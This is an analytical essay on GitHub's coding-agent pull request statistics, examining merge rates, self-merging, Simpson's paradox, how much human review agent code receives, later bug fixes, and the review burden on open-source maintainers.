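Someone who uses an agent on her own program can merge the pull request herself, which shows that she accepted the change but not that anyone else checked it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that submitters had done the merging themselves for 78% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 58% of merged human ones. The paper dates from January, so its data are from 2025 or earlier, but a difference that large could easily produce a four-point gap in merge rates.

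A personal repository may have no second person to review a pull request. A project can also set GitHub to merge a pull request as soon as its tests pass, even if no one is present.

The tasks also differ. Developers are likely to give agents chores they can describe in one sentence and keep the difficult redesigns, which their colleagues may take much longer to agree on. A developer can also run an agent three times and open a pull request only for the attempt that works, so GitHub's count leaves out the two failures. People abandon their own drafts too, but it is harder to discard an afternoon of their own work than ten minutes of an agent's.

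Dependabot could explain part of the gap on its own. In 2025, projects merged only about 35% of the pull requests that it opened. Suppose it opened 7 million in September, and GitHub put them among the 165 million or so without a detected agent. Without them, that group's merge rate would rise from 86% to about 88%, and half of the agents' lead would be gone. (GitHub may have removed Dependabot already, in which case this doesn't apply.)

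The rise in the agents' merge rate from 83% to 90% has a similar problem. Agents started about 18 million pull requests in March and 110 million in September, so most of September's came from new users or new kinds of work. If 18 million of them still had a merge rate of 83%, the other 92 million would need a rate of only about 91% to bring the average to 90%. The rate could have risen by seven points without agents getting any better at the work people were already giving them.

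An overall acceptance rate can mislead. Suppose agents and people each open 100 pull requests, some in repositories where a second person reviews every change and some in repositories where nobody does.

| | Agents: opened | Agents: merged | People: opened | People: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed repositories | 80 | 76 (95%) | 50 | 49 (98%) |
| Reviewed repositories | 20 | 14 (70%) | 50 | 37 (74%) |
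| **All repositories** | **100** | **90 (90%)** | **100** | **86 (86%)** |

The totals match GitHub's September figures, and agents' overall merge rate is four points higher than people's. But their rate is three points lower in unreviewed repositories and four points lower in reviewed ones. Agents lead overall only because they sent 80 of their pull requests to unreviewed repositories, where almost everything gets merged, while people sent 50. If agents had also split their pull requests evenly between the two kinds of repository, their merge rate would have been 82.5%.

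Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The numbers in the table are made up, and nothing in the coverage shows that GitHub's figures contain such a reversal. But agents seem to be more common in new repositories, and their users seem to merge their own pull requests more often. Those are the conditions that would produce one.

### Agents and people in the same projects

Comparing pull requests within the same repository removes much of this problem. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) made this comparison for changes meant to make programs faster, in five repositories where almost all the agents' work came from Devin. Projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the people's. The gap ranged from 16 to 58 percentage points across the five repositories.

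In the study, the agents' pull requests fell behind mainly at approval. A third party approved only 35% of them, against 53% of the people's. Lack of attention wasn't the main problem, since someone other than the author reviewed or commented on 89% of the agents' pull requests and 95% of the people's. Of those a third party approved, 95% of the agents' and 96% of the people's were merged.

The study concludes that agents fall behind at the approval step, but its percentages suggest that this explains less than half of the 39-point gap in merge rates. Multiplying the approval rates by the merge rates after approval gives about 33% for agents and 51% for people. The remaining merges, 8 points for agents and 29 for people, must have happened without a third party's approval. People may have merged more work this way because they were maintainers whom the project already trusted. If so, a person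 new to the project might not have done much better than Devin with the same code.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes two earlier, broader comparisons that also found lower acceptance of agents' pull requests. One found this in popular repositories. The other compared Claude Code's pull requests with ones the same developers had written by hand for the same projects, and found that fewer of Claude Code's were merged. The second comparison is stricter because it rules out the possibility that agents' users are simply less skilled or less trusted.

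Both comparisons use 2025 data, and agents have improved a great deal since. Public projects with many outside contributors are also a small part of what GitHub counted. The results therefore don't contradict the 90%, but they make it unsafe to assume that the same lead exists in projects where somebody has to be persuaded to accept a change.

An unmerged pull request isn't necessarily a bad one either. Among the rejected agent pull requests that researchers sorted by hand in the same overview, the most common causes of rejection were reviewers losing interest, duplication of other work, and failed builds or tests. Larger changes fared worse for every agent, which is a reason to track the 87% figure.

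### How much review the agents' work gets

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. It used only repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least 10 stars, which leaves out most personal experiments. Even so, 44.3% of the pull requests had no human reviewer.

| Agent | Had a human reviewer | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|
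| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours |
| Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes |
| Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes |

In a second sample of 268 pull requests, from 16 July to 14 August, Amplifying found that 54.5% had no human reviewer. The ten-point rise is slightly more than chance would easily produce in samples of this size, though a different mix of agents or projects could also explain it. The rates for single agents are even less reliable, because Amplifying publishes them for agents with as few as ten pull requests.

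*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports almost the opposite trend. In its projects, the share of agent pull requests without any review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the human rate of about 14%. The two sources probably count different things. Amplifying measures whether a person reviewed the work, while *3100 Opinions* may also count reviews by another AI system. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing of AI-generated pull requests, while people often steered the agent instead of checking its code independently.

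The sources agree more on speed. In every month that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* covers, the median agent pull request took less time to merge than the median human one. Faster merging would favor agents under GitHub's two-week limit even if projects eventually merged both kinds equally often.

A quick merge can mean the change was good or that nobody reviewed it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found no visible back-and-forth in 288 of them (79%). In 28 others, reviewers gave feedback that led to changes, and in another 28 they added commits of their own. Those 56 cases included 29 of the sample's 49 Copilot pull requests but only 1 of its 167 Codex pull requests. Codex's work may have needed more correction than this count shows, because users can ask for corrections before there is a pull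 request, and GitHub's page for the pull request won't show them.

People seem to take a little longer to review AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A project that used to need ten rounds of review a week would need about one more, which is small compared with a doubling in the number of pull requests.

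### What happens after the merge

A merged change can still be wrong. Suppose the agent's fix works for three eggs but fails for five, and nobody notices until the next week. The first pull request still counts as a success in the merge rate, even though somebody has to write a second one to correct it.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, measured how often merged pull requests later needed a fix in public repositories with at least 500 stars. For each of 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones, they looked for a later pull request that was labelled as a fix, changed at least one of the same files, and was merged into the same repository within 30 days. They then checked whether that later pull request repaired the earlier change, first by hand on a sample and then with an AI model that agreed with people about as well as people agreed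 with each other.

Of the agent pull requests that the researchers could follow for a full 30 days, 22.9% had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one. Counting later bug fixes in the same files without checking them would have overstated the problem about fivefold.

In the period with data on both groups, 3.68% of agents' merges and 2.34% of people's needed a verified fix within the first month. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39, so the true difference could be small. The data end in July 2025, so the result is more useful as a baseline than as a description of today's agents.

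*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines of code in 182 public repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and recorded when and why later commits changed or removed them. Overall, agents' lines lasted about as long as people's. But bug fixes and other corrections changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate, with a confidence interval from 5% to 112%. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

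Automatic scanners also found more possible security weaknesses per line in the agents' code, at 1.14 times the human rate overall and 1.51 times for the most serious kind. Xia and Miller found no statistically significant difference in how often projects reverted changes, which means undoing them completely. Some of the "human" code in their study surely came from agents that left no trace, so the measured differences are probably too small.

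*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports more favourable results for agents. It covers 37,623 pull requests in 2,807 repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the human rate, and agents' code was less likely than people's to contain warning signs such as a password written into the program. The security finding conflicts with Xia and Miller's. The scanners checked for different weaknesses, and Xia and Miller's data are newer, so the methods, the dates or both may explain the conflict.

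The Codex result also shows how much the choice of measure matters. Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes, 5.5%, among the five agents that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed. When a change is mostly good but contains one mistake, a project will normally fix the mistake and keep the rest, so an agent can have few reverts but many fixes.

Studies differ on who does most of the repairs to agents' code. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that the original agent opened 70% of the pull requests that fixed an agent's work. Xia and Miller, who counted lines instead, found that people made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' code. The difference may matter little to a maintainer, who has to review the repair whoever wrote it.

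Review before merging seems to help. Xia and Miller found that with each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a project's pull requests merged without review, its agents' code needed about 6% more later changes relative to people's code. This is an association, and the six project characteristics they tested, including review, explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Still, it is a reason for caution about a merge rate that may have risen partly because fewer people were reviewing the code.

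### Ordinary practice, or a burden on maintainers

The 40% figure can be a sign that delegation has become ordinary even if agents don't write better code than people, as long as developers rely on the agents' work. The merge figures suggest that they do. Of 110 million agent-started pull requests, 90%, or 99 million, were merged within two weeks. The merge rate also rose as agents' output grew sixfold, when it should have fallen if agents had been flooding projects with junk.

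On this reading, self-merging is hardly an objection. A developer who merges her agent's fix without asking a colleague is delegating in the ordinary way, because she has decided that the fix is good enough for a program she has to maintain, just as she would with her own code. The later repairs don't change this much either, because many teams would accept a bug-fix rate of 4.0% of lines after six months, compared with 2.7% for people, in exchange for work they didn't have to do.

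GitHub's figure has some outside support. Jellyfish reports that agents open nearly half of the pull requests at its customers that use AI most, although those companies are by definition not typical.

The other reading takes the 40% as a count of activity, much of which lands on people who didn't ask for it. GitHub made a good part of this case itself in February 2026. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* describes "AI slop" as large numbers of low-quality and often inaccurate contributions, some of which would take more work to fix than to replace. In many cases, it says, the time needed to review the extra suggestions has risen faster than the number of maintainers. Even without the slop, the volume "can feel like a denial of service attack on human attention". (In a denial of service attack, someone sends a website so many requests that it can't answer the genuine ones.)

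A better merge rate doesn't answer this complaint, because maintainers' workload depends on how many pull requests they receive. If February's rate also applied to March's 18 million agent-started pull requests, about 3 million of them were still unmerged after two weeks. In September, the figure was 11 million, a tenth of 110 million. The number of unmerged pull requests more than tripled even though the merge rate rose by seven points. Many of the 11 million will be abandoned experiments in private repositories that take up nobody's time. But a popular public project can't choose who sends it pull requests, and a platform-wide average of 90% doesn't reduce the number its volunteers have to read.

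*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), which examines pull requests that maintainers labelled as slop, notes that growing queues had stretched review capacity even before coding agents, and that delayed decisions add to the strain on maintainers at risk of burnout. Agents have made it much easier to add to those queues. In November, Liffen and Holleran (2026) wrote in *Beyond code generation*, a guide to Copilot on GitHub's blog, that writing code had become faster but the work around it had not.

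One proposed remedy is to have agents review pull requests too. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that this would relieve maintainers, since contributions wait for weeks and projects are abandoned when their maintainers run out of time. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new designs and code for which someone is legally accountable. Agent review might well shorten the queues, but it would also make the merge rate much harder to interpret, because a merge would often mean only that one AI system had approved another's work.

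The 40% figure better supports the delegation reading, since it mostly describes private repositories where people chose to use an agent. The complaint about maintainers is well founded for public projects, but the figure is poor evidence for it because it doesn't separate pull requests started by maintainers' own agents from those started by strangers' agents.

Both sides could accept the standard Jay Parikh set at Universe, "Completed work, not more code". The merge rate comes closer to this than the number of pull requests opened, but EconoTimes cautions that GitHub's figures don't measure whether the resulting software is good or useful. Unfinished work can even raise these figures. If the agent's egg fix fails for five eggs and the agent repairs it a week later, GitHub counts two agent-started pull requests and two merges, whereas a fix that was right the first time would have counted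 as one of each.
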